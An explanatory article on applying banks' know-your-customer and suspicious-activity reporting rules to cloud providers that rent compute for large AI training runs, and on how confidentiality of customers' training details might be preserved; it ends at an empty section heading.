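# Know-your-customer rules for AI computing power: can large training runs be verified without exposing customers' secrets?

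## What does know-your-customer mean for AI computing power?

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require a business to establish who its customer is, who owns or controls that customer, and what the customer wants the service for. The duty begins before the service starts and continues while it lasts. Anti-money-laundering laws have long imposed such rules on banks. Since 2023, researchers, companies and governments have considered similar rules for companies that rent out computing power for AI. The aim is for governments to know who is building the largest AI models. This is difficult because developers treat much of what they do on the rented machines as a trade secret, often including how much computing they did.

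### Compute, and why regulators look at it

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI models. During training, computers process a very large amount of data and adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. A training run is the computation that produces a finished set of parameters. Inference is the use of the finished model, for instance to answer a question.

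The unit for the size of a training run is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one arithmetic operation on real numbers. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, keep this total apart from FLOP per second, which measures how fast a chip or a cluster of chips can work. The two connect through a simple formula, which *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) sets out for cloud providers:

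compute = peak FLOP per second of one chip × utilisation × seconds of use × number of chips

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that it reaches in practice. If a developer rents 20,000 chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and runs them at 40 per cent utilisation for 90 days, the run uses about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Real runs have gone higher. As of September 2026, the largest run known to Epoch AI, a non-profit institute that tracks AI development, trained Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, using about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that training Grok 4 cost about $500 million. Runs of this size need tens of thousands of specialised AI chips, fast connections between them, and a building with as much power as a town. The largest data centre in Epoch AI's records has the computing power of roughly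 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips, draws about 1.1 gigawatts and cost $35 billion.

Many AI developers rent their computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Google's and Meta's AI laboratories belong to companies that own huge numbers of chips. A developer also rents much more computing power than any one training run uses. OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly equally between inference and research and development, and Epoch AI had earlier estimated that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than the final training runs of released models.

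*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons for a regulator to start with computing power rather than data or algorithms. Large clusters are detectable because they fill big buildings and use a great deal of electricity. They are excludable because whoever holds the chips can cut a user off, whereas nobody can recall an algorithm after publication. They are quantifiable because an inspector can count chips and look up their specifications. Finally, supply is concentrated, with a few firms dominating the main steps of chip production. Ownership of the finished chips is also concentrated; by Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024.

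Sastry and colleagues concede that detecting a data centre does not reveal which models are inside it. Finding that out requires the owner to monitor how customers use the machines and report some of what it learns, which raises privacy concerns.

Compute is also an imperfect measure of what a model can do. On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capability. He attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. A rule that covers only the very largest runs would therefore miss some of the most capable models. Still, compute is the input that outsiders have the best chance of measuring.

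### From banks to clouds

KYC is a sequence of steps, each relying on the ones before it. When a bank takes on a company as a client, it first identifies the company by its name, registration, directors and beneficial owners (the people who ultimately own or control it, even if the paperwork names others). The bank then checks this information against official registers and documents. Next, it assesses risk by asking what business the client is in, where its money comes from and whether it appears on a sanctions list, and it examines higher-risk clients more closely. The bank uses this assessment to establish what activity to expect in the account, then monitors the account for anything that doesn't fit. It reports suspicious activity to the state, and in some cases refuses the client or ends the relationship.

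A cloud company could follow the same order. Its equivalent of an oddly behaving account might be a customer who said it would serve a chatbot to the public but whose chip use looks like training. A bank sees who pays whom and how much, whereas a cloud company sees what type of chips a customer used, how many and for how long, but normally not what the chips computed.

Microsoft, which would itself be subject to such a rule, made an early and prominent call to extend the banking rule to AI. Its policy paper *Governing AI* (May 2023) proposed "KY3C", short for know your cloud, your customer and your content. Developers of powerful models would have to use licensed data centres. The operators of those data centres would, for sensitive uses, know who was using the models, and labels would help the public recognise AI-made content. Microsoft also floated the idea that operators should report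 to a regulator any substantial use of compute consistent with a large training run. Microsoft already had such a customer in OpenAI, for whose exclusive use it had built a supercomputer in Iowa with more than 10,000 advanced graphics chips.

### The Egan and Heim proposal

Five months later, Egan and Heim (2023) turned the idea into a detailed design in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. They started from a gap in American export controls. The United States had restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China, but a Chinese company could still rent the same chips over the internet, and no rule required American cloud companies to check who their customers were. Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban on such rentals, arguing that a cloud company can see how much computing power a customer uses and cut off access at any time, whereas a seller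 cannot take back an exported chip. They also wanted the scheme to serve safety at home by showing the government which companies were working on frontier AI.

Their scheme had four parts.

1. A threshold, in total FLOP, above which the duties would apply. They suggested starting at the level of the leading models of the day, such as GPT-4, which would have caught only a handful of developers, and revising the figure regularly. Providers would keep a running count for each customer, with warnings at, say, 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold.
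2. Duties for compute providers: gather and verify information about customers, look for fraud, keep records, report customers who match a "high-risk" profile, and deny service where the rules require it.
3. A new unit in the US Department of Commerce to design the scheme with industry, run it and enforce it.
4. Agreement with other countries, and in time an intergovernmental body like the Financial Action Task Force, which sets the global standards against money laundering.

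The information to collect is almost the same as what a bank requires. Company details include the name, proof of incorporation, legal form, registered address, directors, senior managers, board members, articles of association and tax number. Key personnel and every beneficial owner would give their full name and aliases, date and place of birth, nationality, home address and a government identity number. Egan and Heim use the US Treasury's definition of a beneficial owner, which covers anyone who exercises substantial control over a company or owns at least 25 per cent of it. The customer would also describe in general terms how it planned to use the compute and, where relevant, to whom it would sublet. Little of this should trouble an honest developer, since its bank already has most of the information.

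Some of the suggested "high-risk" profiles are matters of record, such as whether a customer is on the US sanctions list or on the Entity List of organisations under export restrictions. Others call for judgement, such as whether a board has significant ties to a "country of concern", whether large amounts of data flow to or from such a country, or whether the origin of funding is unclear. One criterion is a request for much more compute than today's leading models usually take. This would flag a well-funded newcomer as readily as a dangerous one, and the government would learn about an unusually ambitious project from the resulting report before the project had begun.

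Microsoft suggested reports triggered by size alone, much as American banks automatically report large cash transactions. Egan and Heim would have providers check and record every customer above the threshold but report only those who match a profile, which is closer to a bank's report of suspicious activity. This difference affects how many secrets reach the state.

The scheme's proponents claimed that it would not require providers to look at customers' code or data. Cloud companies bill by the chip-hour, so they already have the figures they need to calculate total compute. Customers also have to specify the type of cluster and the connections between chips when they order. Orders for large training runs, worth tens of millions of dollars, usually go through a sales team, so a provider is unlikely to overlook one.

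The claim is convincing for identity and quantity but weaker for purpose. Egan and Heim admit that a provider can collect a customer's stated plans but may struggle to verify them, because training and large-scale inference both use a great deal of compute, and because some providers sell "confidential computing", which makes it technically impossible for them to see a customer's data. They hoped that the pattern of chip use would be indicative enough to prompt further questions. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) notes a legal objection as well: in 2024 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, judged KYC for cloud providers to be incompatible with other regulations, including privacy rules.

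Binding rules have followed since the proposal, including the European Union's duties for models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, but they have not closed the gap it addressed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) compared the European, American and British approaches in April 2026 and found that all three relied on compute figures that developers reported themselves, and that none had an independent technical means of checking them.

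### Secret from whom?

A promise to keep a customer's information confidential means little unless it specifies who the information will be kept from. For a training run, that could be the compute provider, the regulator, or everyone else, meaning rivals and the public.

Banks keep customers' information confidential mainly from rivals and the public. The bank itself sees every payment, and the state receives reports that name customers. If AI developers accepted the same arrangement, most of what the scheme would need already exists, and the remaining work would be to protect the reports.

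AI developers have more reason than bank customers to want secrecy from their provider. A bank seldom competes with the businesses whose accounts it holds, whereas Google rents chips to Anthropic and trains competing models of its own. Egan and Heim point out that cloud contracts bar providers from examining customers' activity in detail, but a contract is a weaker protection than a technical barrier when the provider would profit from looking. Secrecy from the regulator is harder to grant, because the rule exists to inform the regulator. How much the regulator must learn depends on what it wants to check. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) judged in *Governing Through the Cloud* that providers could probably tell from information they already held whether a job was large-scale training and how much compute it had used. Checking what kind of data went into a model, or whether the developer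 had run a particular safety test, would have required direct access to the customer's code and data.

What, then, does a developer want to protect?

- Its training data, which it may have bought, collected or produced at great expense.
- Its code, including the design of the model and the software that trains it.
- The model's parameters. Anyone who copies them has the finished model without paying for the training run.
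- Its methods, meaning the know-how that makes a run succeed. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the new techniques behind "reasoning" models let a developer reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the initial training compute, so a method can be worth a large part of a training budget.
- The size and timing of its runs.

Laboratories commonly keep the size of their training runs private for competitive reasons, even though it seems less sensitive than the other details. McCandlish acknowledged that Anthropic's disclosure would hurt the company competitively, IT之家 reported. Some developers publish so little that Epoch AI has had to infer the compute behind their models from benchmark scores. A reliable figure can reveal a developer's strategy. For example, Epoch AI concluded from outside estimates that OpenAI had probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5,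 and explained this by a shift of effort towards the later stages of training. A rival that knew the true figure early enough could have drawn the same conclusion before the model came out. The start date of a very large run is also sensitive because it hints at when a new model will appear.

A regulator that only wants to know about large runs needs the size of each run and the name of the developer. The provider already knows both, at least roughly, from its own bills. The regulator doesn't need the data, code, parameters or methods, and in principle these can all stay hidden from the regulator, the provider and rivals. The question is whether a regulator can reliably learn who trained a model and how large the run was, while the provider learns no more than it needs to run its business and rivals learn nothing.

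## How do banks keep client affairs confidential while reporting to the state?

Banks must keep their clients' affairs confidential while also reporting to the state. English judges spelled out the duty of confidentiality in the 1920s, and the US Congress created a broad duty to report in 1970. Many of the detailed rules since then exist to keep the two duties from conflicting.

### The duty of silence

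In 1922 a London bank manager telephoned the employer of a customer named Tournier, who had an overdraft of just under £10 and had stopped repaying it. The manager had noticed that a £45 cheque made out to Tournier had ended up with a bookmaker. He told two directors of the company that Tournier owed the bank money and seemed to be dealing with bookmakers. The company did not renew Tournier's contract, and he sued the bank.

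The case that followed, the Court of Appeal's *Tournier v National Provincial and Union Bank of England* (1924), is still the starting point for English law on the subject. The judges held that every contract between a bank and its customer contains an implied promise of secrecy. It covers the state of the account, the transactions on it and whatever else the bank learns about the customer through keeping the account. Two of the three judges applied the promise even to the news about the bookmaker, which the bank had picked up by following another customer's cheque. A bank may break its silence when:

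- the law compels it to;
- it has a duty to the public to do so;
- its own interests require it, as when it claims payment of an overdraft;
- the customer consents, expressly or by implication.

In 1924, few statutes required banks to hand over customer information. McDonald (2026), in *A Bank's Duty of Confidentiality*, finds dozens of relevant statutes today, some of which require banks to report without waiting for a formal request. Judges have narrowly interpreted the exceptions that allow disclosure with the customer's consent or in the bank's own interests. They were sceptical when a bank shared customer information within its corporate group to guard against default, and they refused to treat the old custom of giving banker's references as implied consent. McDonald also doubts that the exception for a bank's own interests applies when the bank is simply trying to improve its commercial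 position. If cloud companies owed the same duty, a company that studied a rival's training jobs to improve its own models would have the same difficulty.

A computing provider might well owe its customers a similar duty of confidentiality, at least in England. Tyree's *Tournier unbound* describes a 2014 case, *AVB v TDD*, in which the judge applied part of the Tournier reasoning to a confidential relationship outside banking by reading "service provider" in place of "bank". But in 2011 an Australian court held that a bank owed no such duty to guarantors of a customer's loan who were not customers themselves.

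### Records that someone else holds

American courts recognised a similar duty, as the Supreme Court of Idaho did in 1961 in *Peterson v. Idaho First National Bank*. But a promise between a bank and its customer does not bind Congress. Despite its name, the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 required banks to keep records of their customers' transactions and to report some of them to the Treasury.

Bankers, bank customers and the American Civil Liberties Union challenged the Act under the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. The Supreme Court upheld it by six votes to three in *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974). The majority reasoned that a bank that only keeps records gives the government nothing, since the government still needs legal process to see them. The majority considered the reports sent directly to the government reasonable because the bank was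 itself a party to the transactions and the rule covered only unusually large cash dealings. The Court did not decide whether the domestic reports violated customers' own rights, because none of the customers who sued had shown that they made transactions large enough to report. Justice Powell, who voted with the majority, warned that a significant extension of the reporting duty would trouble him, because a person's payments reveal much about their activities and beliefs.

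Two years later Powell wrote the opinion in *United States v. Miller* (1976), which settled most of the remaining question against customers. Federal agents investigating an illegal whiskey still in Georgia had obtained the suspect's account records from two banks by subpoena, without the banks telling him. The Court held that he had no constitutional ground to object. The cheques and deposit slips were the banks' business records rather than his private papers, and anyone who reveals their affairs to a bank takes the risk that the bank will pass them on. Lawyers call this the third-party doctrine. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) the Court refused to extend it to long-term records of a mobile phone's location, but did not change the rule for bank records.

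Congress responded to *Miller* with the Right to Financial Privacy Act of 1978. A federal agency that wants a customer's bank records must generally use a subpoena, a warrant or a formal written request, or get the customer's consent. In many cases it must also notify the customer, who can then object in court. The Act has gaps that would matter to an AI developer. It protects only individuals and partnerships of up to five people, not corporations. It doesn't bind state governments, and it exempts the reports that banks must file under other federal laws, including the Bank Secrecy Act.

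A cloud company's bills and usage logs resemble the records in *Miller* because they are the company's own business records about a customer who chose to deal with it. The code and data that a customer stores with the company have more protection, because the Stored Communications Act of 1986 restricts how the government can obtain them. But under the same Act, investigators can use a subpoena to get a customer's name, means of payment, and length and type of service. A developer that wanted to keep the size of its training runs from rivals could therefore expect little protection from the Constitution. The protection would have to come from the law that created the reporting duty, as it does for the most sensitive bank reports.

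### Reports triggered by size

American banks file two main reports with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that serves as the country's financial intelligence unit. The simpler one is the currency transaction report (CTR). The federal regulation *Filing obligations for reports of transactions in currency* (eCFR) requires banks to report each deposit, withdrawal, exchange or other transfer of more than $10,000 in cash. Several smaller cash transactions on the same day can count as one.

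Banks have little discretion in this procedure. When software or a teller notices that a transaction exceeds the reporting threshold, the bank checks the identity of the person making it. If that person is acting for someone else, such as an employer, the bank collects the other party's details too. The report includes names, addresses, taxpayer numbers and details of the transaction. eCFR's *Filing of reports* sets a deadline of 15 days after the transaction and requires the bank to keep a copy for five years. Banks may exempt some customers, such as government bodies and established businesses that regularly handle a lot of cash. A CTR does not imply suspicion, and the bank may tell the customer about it.

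The Act asked for reports that would be highly useful to investigators and left the details to the Treasury, which set the $10,000 threshold by regulation in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation. *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), a review by Congress's audit office, the GAO, puts the 2023 equivalent at about $72,880. Nicholas Anthony of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, bases a legal argument on the threshold's age. He points out that $10,000 would buy two Corvettes when the Supreme Court accepted the rule because it covered "abnormally large" transactions.

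The Treasury may change the figure. FinCEN's director, Andrea Gacki, told lawmakers in July 2026 that senior officials might take steps to raise the reporting thresholds (Roland, 2026, *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties to raise AML*). In September, *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was considering higher thresholds and might also take into account how long a bank had known a customer.

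### Reports triggered by suspicion

The suspicious activity report, or SAR, depends on judgement. eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions* requires one when a transaction, or several added together, involves at least $5,000 and the bank "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" one of the following:

- the money comes from crime, or the customer is trying to disguise where it came from;
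- the customer has designed the transaction to evade the reporting rules;
- the transaction has no apparent lawful purpose, or is not the sort of thing this customer would normally do, and the bank has looked into it and found no reasonable explanation.

The last of these relies on what a bank has learned about a customer's normal activity through its know-your-customer checks. Similarly, a compute provider could count chip-hours without knowing anything about the customer's plans, but it would need a stated plan and a usage history to call a job suspicious.

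The bank has 30 days to file the report after it first detects the relevant facts. If it has no suspect by then, it may take up to 30 more days to identify one. If something needs immediate attention, such as ongoing money laundering, the bank must also telephone law enforcement straight away. The report identifies the people involved, as far as the bank knows them, gives dates and amounts, and includes a narrative explaining what looked wrong.

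Money services businesses, such as money transmitters and cheque cashers, have a lower threshold for reporting suspicious transactions. eCFR's *Reports by money services businesses of suspicious transactions* sets it at $2,000, or $5,000 when an issuer of money orders or traveller's cheques identifies the transactions by reviewing clearance records. These businesses must also report any customer who uses them to facilitate crime, and they get no extra 30 days to identify a suspect. If several of them handle the same transaction, one complete report is enough.

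When a bank files a SAR, it keeps the supporting documents itself for five years. The regulation treats them as if the bank had filed them, and FinCEN, law enforcement agencies and the bank's own supervisors can ask for them without a subpoena. FinCEN's central database holds a description of the suspicious activity, while the account statements and correspondence stay in thousands of separate banks until someone needs them. Under the same arrangement for compute, the government would hold a customer's name and a total in FLOP, and the provider would keep the detailed usage logs. This would limit what a thief could take from the central database, but an authorised official could still see the logs by asking for them.

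### Keeping a report secret

No bank or bank employee may disclose a suspicious activity report (SAR), or any information that would reveal that one exists, especially to the client. Officials worry that a leak would warn suspects, discourage banks from reporting and endanger the employees who file the reports.

The ban also covers disclosing that no report was filed. FinCEN's *Confidentiality of Suspicious Activity Reports*, the 2010 rule that set out the present system, explains why with an example. Suppose someone suing a bank demands its files on companies A, B and C, including its decisions on whether to report them, and the bank has filed a SAR only on A. If the bank hands over the files on B and C but withholds the one on A, it reveals that it reported A. Banks must therefore withhold anything stating that they did not file a SAR. The same problem would arise with AI developers if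 those whom no provider had reported could say so publicly, because rivals would suspect that the ones that stayed silent had been reported.

An account statement or transfer record does not become secret because the bank has reported it in a SAR, even if an experienced reader could guess from it that the SAR exists. Bank staff were often unsure how much they could tell customers, and several agencies tried to settle the point in September 2026. According to FinCEN's *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* (2026), a bank may ask a customer about the purpose of a payment or the source of the money. It may also say that it is restricting or closing an account because of suspected fraud or other suspicious activity, and discuss the dates, amounts and parties involved. It may not reveal that it has filed a report.

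This division suits banks better than it would suit AI developers. SAR secrecy is meant to keep suspects from learning about an investigation, not to keep a client's business secrets from competitors. FinCEN accepts that a bank may have to produce ordinary business records in a civil lawsuit even when a SAR is based on them. For a developer, those ordinary records would be the sensitive part, because rivals want to know the number of chips, the dates and the total compute. A compute law that copied the SAR rule word for word would keep the existence of a report secret but rely on contracts and court orders to protect its most valuable contents.

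Government officials are under a similar ban. They may disclose a SAR only as their official duties under the Bank Secrecy Act require. They can share it with another agency, a grand jury or an appropriate committee of Congress, and can give it to a criminal defendant when it could help clear the defendant. They may not give it to journalists or private litigants, and nobody can obtain either kind of report through a freedom-of-information request. A bank that receives a subpoena for a SAR from an unauthorised party must refuse and inform FinCEN. In the 2010 rulemaking, FinCEN turned down a request to let prospective buyers of a bank see its SARs, and told banks not to send copies to state agencies that had no role in enforcing the Act.

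FinCEN's *SAR Confidentiality Reminder for Internal and External Counsel of Financial Institutions* (2012) warned that, despite these limits, a growing number of private parties were seeking SARs for use in civil cases. FinCEN's *Maintaining the Confidentiality of Suspicious Activity Reports* (2010), which followed press accounts of possible leaks, put the maximum civil penalty for unauthorized disclosure at $100,000 per violation. A criminal conviction could bring a fine of up to $250,000, up to five years in prison, or both. A bank whose weak controls led to the disclosure could owe a further $25,000 a day.

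Banks would be reluctant to report their clients even in secret, because the clients might find out and sue. Congress therefore gave banks a safe harbour, meaning immunity from civil liability for filing a report and for not telling the client about it. Since 2001 the immunity has expressly covered claims under contracts and arbitration agreements, so a client cannot hold a bank liable for breaking its implied promise of confidentiality by reporting. Compute providers would need similar immunity, because their contracts also restrict what they may do with customers' information. Banks asked FinCEN to extend the safe harbour to cases where they had investigated a client and decided not to report, but FinCEN answered that the statute did not allow it. Because only filing brings immunity, a cautious bank has a reason to file when in doubt.

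### Who in government can read the reports

Client information that banks share with the state is only as safe as the state's controls. American banks used to report suspicious activity to several agencies on several forms. In 1996, FinCEN and the banking regulators moved to one form, one filing location and one database for these reports. Banks also file currency transaction reports (CTRs) with FinCEN.

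An agency that wants direct access to the reports must sign an agreement with FinCEN on how it may use them. Its staff then search the database through a secure web application, and FinCEN records what they look at. GAO counted 327 federal, state and local law enforcement agencies with direct access when it surveyed them for its 2024 review. Financial regulators and intelligence agencies also use the system. A police force without an agreement can ask FinCEN, or a designated coordinator in its state, to run a search.

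Bulk copying is the weakest point. As of March 2023, nine federal agencies had agreements that let them download the data into their computer systems and combine it with other records. The agencies must log who uses it, but FinCEN does not track those searches. FinCEN recommends other precautions to anyone who handles SARs, such as limiting access to those who need to know, reading them in restricted areas and putting cover sheets on paper copies. These measures make misuse easier to trace, but they still leave many people with access. A developer that wants to keep the start date of its next training run secret would have reason to ask for a much shorter list of readers.

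### One company, two transactions

Suppose a catering company deposits $14,000 in cash on 2 March. The bank checks the identity of the employee who brought the money, records that she was acting for the company, and files a currency transaction report (CTR) by 17 March. If the company takes a lot of cash at weddings, the bank doesn't need to look into the deposit any further.

On 20 April the company sends $60,000 to a newly formed trading firm abroad. The bank has nothing on file to suggest that the company buys anything from that country, and its software flags the payment the next day. A bank employee asks the company what the payment was for and requests an invoice. The company says it was for kitchen equipment, but the invoice lists textiles. The payment doesn't fit the customer and the bank has no reasonable explanation for it, so the bank files a SAR by 21 May. It may also close the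 account and say it has concerns about suspicious activity, but it cannot mention the report.

| Who | The cash deposit | The transfer abroad | Whether a SAR exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | Everything, including who brought the cash | The payment, the invoice and the client's explanation | Yes |
| FinCEN | The contents of the CTR | The contents of the SAR, and the bank's documents on request | Yes |
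| Police with database access | The CTR, if they search for it | The SAR, if they search for it, and the documents on request | Yes, if they search |
| Client | Its own deposit, and the CTR if the bank mentions it | Its own payment and the bank's questions | No, though it may guess |
| Rival caterer | Nothing | Nothing, unless a lawsuit brings out the bank's records | No |
| Public | Nothing | Nothing, unless the records come out in court | No |

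In this example, the bank and the rival are different companies. If an AI developer rented chips from a competitor, that competitor would have all the information in the bank's row before any report reached the state.

### Questions from the state to the banks

Investigators sometimes start with a name rather than a bank's report, and want to know which banks the person uses. Shortly after the attacks of 11 September 2001, American regulators gave banks access to a "Control List" of people and organisations that the FBI and other agencies had identified. Wolters Kluwer's compliance manual *Regulations to encourage cooperation* notes that regulators asked banks to respond if they had done business with anyone on it.

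Section 314(a) of the USA PATRIOT Act, passed that October, turned the practice into a formal system. An agency investigating terrorism or money laundering certifies to FinCEN that it has credible evidence or reasonable suspicion against a named person. FinCEN sends the name to thousands of financial institutions, usually as part of a list that goes out every two weeks. Each institution searches for accounts that the person holds or has held in the past 12 months, and for certain transactions in the past six months. It replies only if it finds a match, and must do so within 14 days. The reply gives enough information to identify the account or transaction, but investigators must use a subpoena or other legal process to get the full records. The institution may not tell the customer about FinCEN's request.

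This intrudes on clients much less than a standing duty to report. Institutions keep the records of everyone who is not on the list, and the government learns only where a suspect has an account. However, thousands of institutions learn that an agency suspects the people on the list. The method also works only if the agency already has a name. A regulator could use it to ask every cloud company whether a particular developer was a customer, but not to discover a large training run by a developer it had never heard of.

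### How the model spread

Criminals can move money to whichever country has the weakest checks, so the United States and its allies had good reason to want others to adopt similar rules. The G7 countries set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989, and it published its first 40 recommendations the following year. The recommendations are not a treaty, but member governments examine one another's laws and practice, and the FATF publicly lists countries with serious failings. Being listed makes foreign banks more wary of dealing with a country. More than 200 countries and territories have committed to the standards.

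Recommendation 10 makes the basic KYC steps an international standard. Banks must check a customer when they open an account, carry out certain large one-off transactions, suspect a crime, or doubt information they collected earlier. Other recommendations require countries to create a financial intelligence unit, make banks keep records for at least five years, protect banks that report in good faith, and forbid banks to warn the client. Countries must also ensure that secrecy laws do not prevent these measures.

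Governments still argue about how often banks should repeat the checks. In November 2026 FinCEN proposed to write into regulation an existing exemption, under which American banks need not check a company's owners again each time the company opens another account, as EconoTimes' *US Treasury proposes changes to customer due diligence rules* reported. Earlier that year, FinCEN (2026) had proposed a wider reform of banks' anti-money-laundering programmes.

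The FATF's standards require banks to report suspicions but let each country decide whether to require automatic reports of large cash transactions. England does not require them, and its banks report under the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002 only when they know or suspect, or have reasonable grounds to suspect, that someone is laundering money. A bank employee who tips off the client commits a crime. McDonald emphasises that the Act gives banks no general permission to share customer information, and advises them to identify the exact legal basis for each disclosure, hand over no more than it requires and record what they gave to whom.

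English law also gives the authorities a chance to act before the money moves. A bank that suspects a payment involves criminal property can ask the National Crime Agency for consent to make it, and consent protects the bank from prosecution. The agency has seven working days to answer. If it refuses, the bank must normally wait another 31 days while investigators decide whether to freeze the money, and a court can extend that period. An American SAR, by contrast, usually arrives after the transaction, and filing one does not in itself block a payment.

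## How well has the banking system worked?

American financial institutions filed 28.7 million reports on their customers in one year, Anthony (2026) told Congress in *Modernizing the BSA for Financial Crime in the 21st Century*. The reports are worthwhile only if they help the authorities catch criminals and the authorities keep them confidential. There is plenty of evidence about how often officials open the reports, but much less about how much crime the reports prevent. Few leaks have become public, though one was very large.

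### How often investigators open the reports

The best evidence on how law enforcement uses banks' reports comes from the GAO's 2024 review of currency transaction reports (CTRs). The GAO analysed FinCEN's data on about 167 million CTRs from fiscal years 2014 to 2023, including records of which ones law enforcement had opened. It also surveyed 327 law enforcement agencies, of which 60 per cent replied.

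By the end of the period, investigators had opened about 5.4 per cent of the CTRs through FinCEN's portal. The share was only slightly higher, at 7.6 per cent, for reports from 2014, which had been available the longest. For 2023, GAO also counted access through agencies' own systems, and found that agencies had opened less than 3 per cent of the ten years' reports that year.

These figures measure access, which is only a rough guide to use. A portal user can download up to 5,000 reports at once, and all of them count as accessed even if nobody reads them. But a user can also see part of a report in the search results without leaving any record. The 5.4 per cent also excludes the internal systems of agencies that download the data in bulk, and GAO did not study intelligence agencies.

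A low share does not prove that the reports are useless, because investigators search them like an index. In GAO's survey, an estimated 96 per cent of agencies had used CTRs in the previous three years, 91 per cent considered them important, and 47 per cent searched them in every investigation or prosecution. But these are the opinions of agencies that get the reports for free. About 90 per cent said that they could have used suspicious activity reports (SARs) instead, and 64 per cent said that this would have been about as efficient.

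GAO's estimate of the effect of a higher threshold is more reliable, because it is based on a count of actual reports. If the $10,000 threshold had kept pace with inflation, reaching about $72,880 in 2023, institutions would have filed at least 90 per cent fewer CTRs in every year since 2014. A threshold of $20,000 would have cut the 2023 total by 65 per cent. But investigators would have lost some reports they do open. They opened a larger share of reports above $50,000 (3.4 per cent in 2023) than of those below (2.2 per cent), but most of the reports they opened were for $20,000 or less, because there are so many of them.

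### How much crime the reports stop

SARs seem to attract more attention than CTRs. From 2019 to 2022, institutions reported over 900,000 instances of structuring (splitting up cash transactions to avoid a CTR) a year, and agencies opened SARs about structuring through the portal more than 450,000 times a year. These figures don't give a usage rate, because several agents may open the same report. In 2018 the Bank Policy Institute, a trade group for large banks, surveyed 19 institutions about the previous year. Among those that kept track, a median of 4 per cent of SARs led to a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement. This figure understates use, because an investigator can read a SAR without contacting the bank.

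Anthony compares the 28.7 million reports with the 275 investigations they prompted. The comparison is unfair to the system because the 275 come from a single agency, the criminal investigation division of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS-CI), and GAO found that few other agencies track such outcomes. The number also leaves out investigations that began some other way and later relied on a bank's report. IRS-CI opened only about 35 cases a year based on CTRs between 2020 and 2022, but an estimated 91 per cent of agencies had used CTRs at least occasionally to find leads in existing cases.

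Another test is how much criminal money the authorities recover. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities worldwide seize or freeze less than 1 per cent of criminal proceeds, and probably about 0.2 per cent. Europol, the European Union's police agency, estimated that EU countries confiscated 1.1 per cent of criminal proceeds between 2010 and 2014. Ronald Pol, a researcher in New Zealand, concluded in 2020 that anti-money-laundering policy affects less than 0.1 per cent of criminal finances.

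These estimates are imprecise because nobody knows how much criminals earn. The UN put criminal proceeds at between 2.3 and 5.5 per cent of the world's economic output, but the recovered share would be small at either end of that range. The implications for bank reporting are less clear, because police recover some money without help from banks, and the figures leave out criminals whom the rules deter or force into slower and more expensive ways of moving cash.

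More than fifty years after banks began filing currency transaction reports (CTRs), the government still cannot say how many convictions depended on them. Congress sought better evidence in the Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020, which required the Department of Justice to report statistics on how banks' reports contribute to investigations and their outcomes. The department's second annual report, for fiscal year 2022, contained no outcome figures specifically for CTRs. Part of the difficulty is that agencies did not design their records to track what CTRs contribute. Some search all types of report at once, and officials from four agencies told GAO that they do not mention CTRs in warrants or court records.

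### What compliance costs, and which clients pay for it

Critics usually put the cost of compliance at $59 billion a year. The figure appears to come from a 2023 survey by Forrester Consulting for LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which has an interest in the result because it sells compliance products. Republicans on the House Financial Services Committee (2026) cited the survey in a letter to FinCEN. The figure is only a rough guide to the cost of the Bank Secrecy Act, because the survey included Canada as well as the United States and covered financial crime compliance in general.

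Estimates of the cost of a single CTR also vary widely. GAO calculated from FinCEN's figures that a CTR costs an institution about $3.40 on average. Some banks and credit unions found this reasonable, while others gave figures from $10 to $81, saying that FinCEN had ignored the time that managers and specialists spend on reviews. Even at $81 each, the 20.9 million CTRs of 2023 would have cost about $1.7 billion, or 3 per cent of the supposed total. If that total is even roughly right, most of the money goes on checking customers, monitoring accounts and deciding what is suspicious, rather than on reports triggered by size alone.

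Some of the burden falls on clients whom banks turn away, a practice known as de-risking. A bank that expects a client to need a lot of monitoring, or to attract a regulator's attention, may find it cheaper to close the account. Anthony points to banks that have left towns near the Mexican border, where cross-border payments are common, and to similar problems in the Caribbean. In a 2018 survey, GAO auditors estimated that about 80 per cent of banks in the border region had closed accounts for money-laundering risk between 2014 and 2016. This is good evidence that the practice was widespread there, but not of how many of the clients were honest. Compute providers could likewise turn away a small foreign laboratory if its business might not be worth the cost of checking its owners.

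### How penalties changed what banks report

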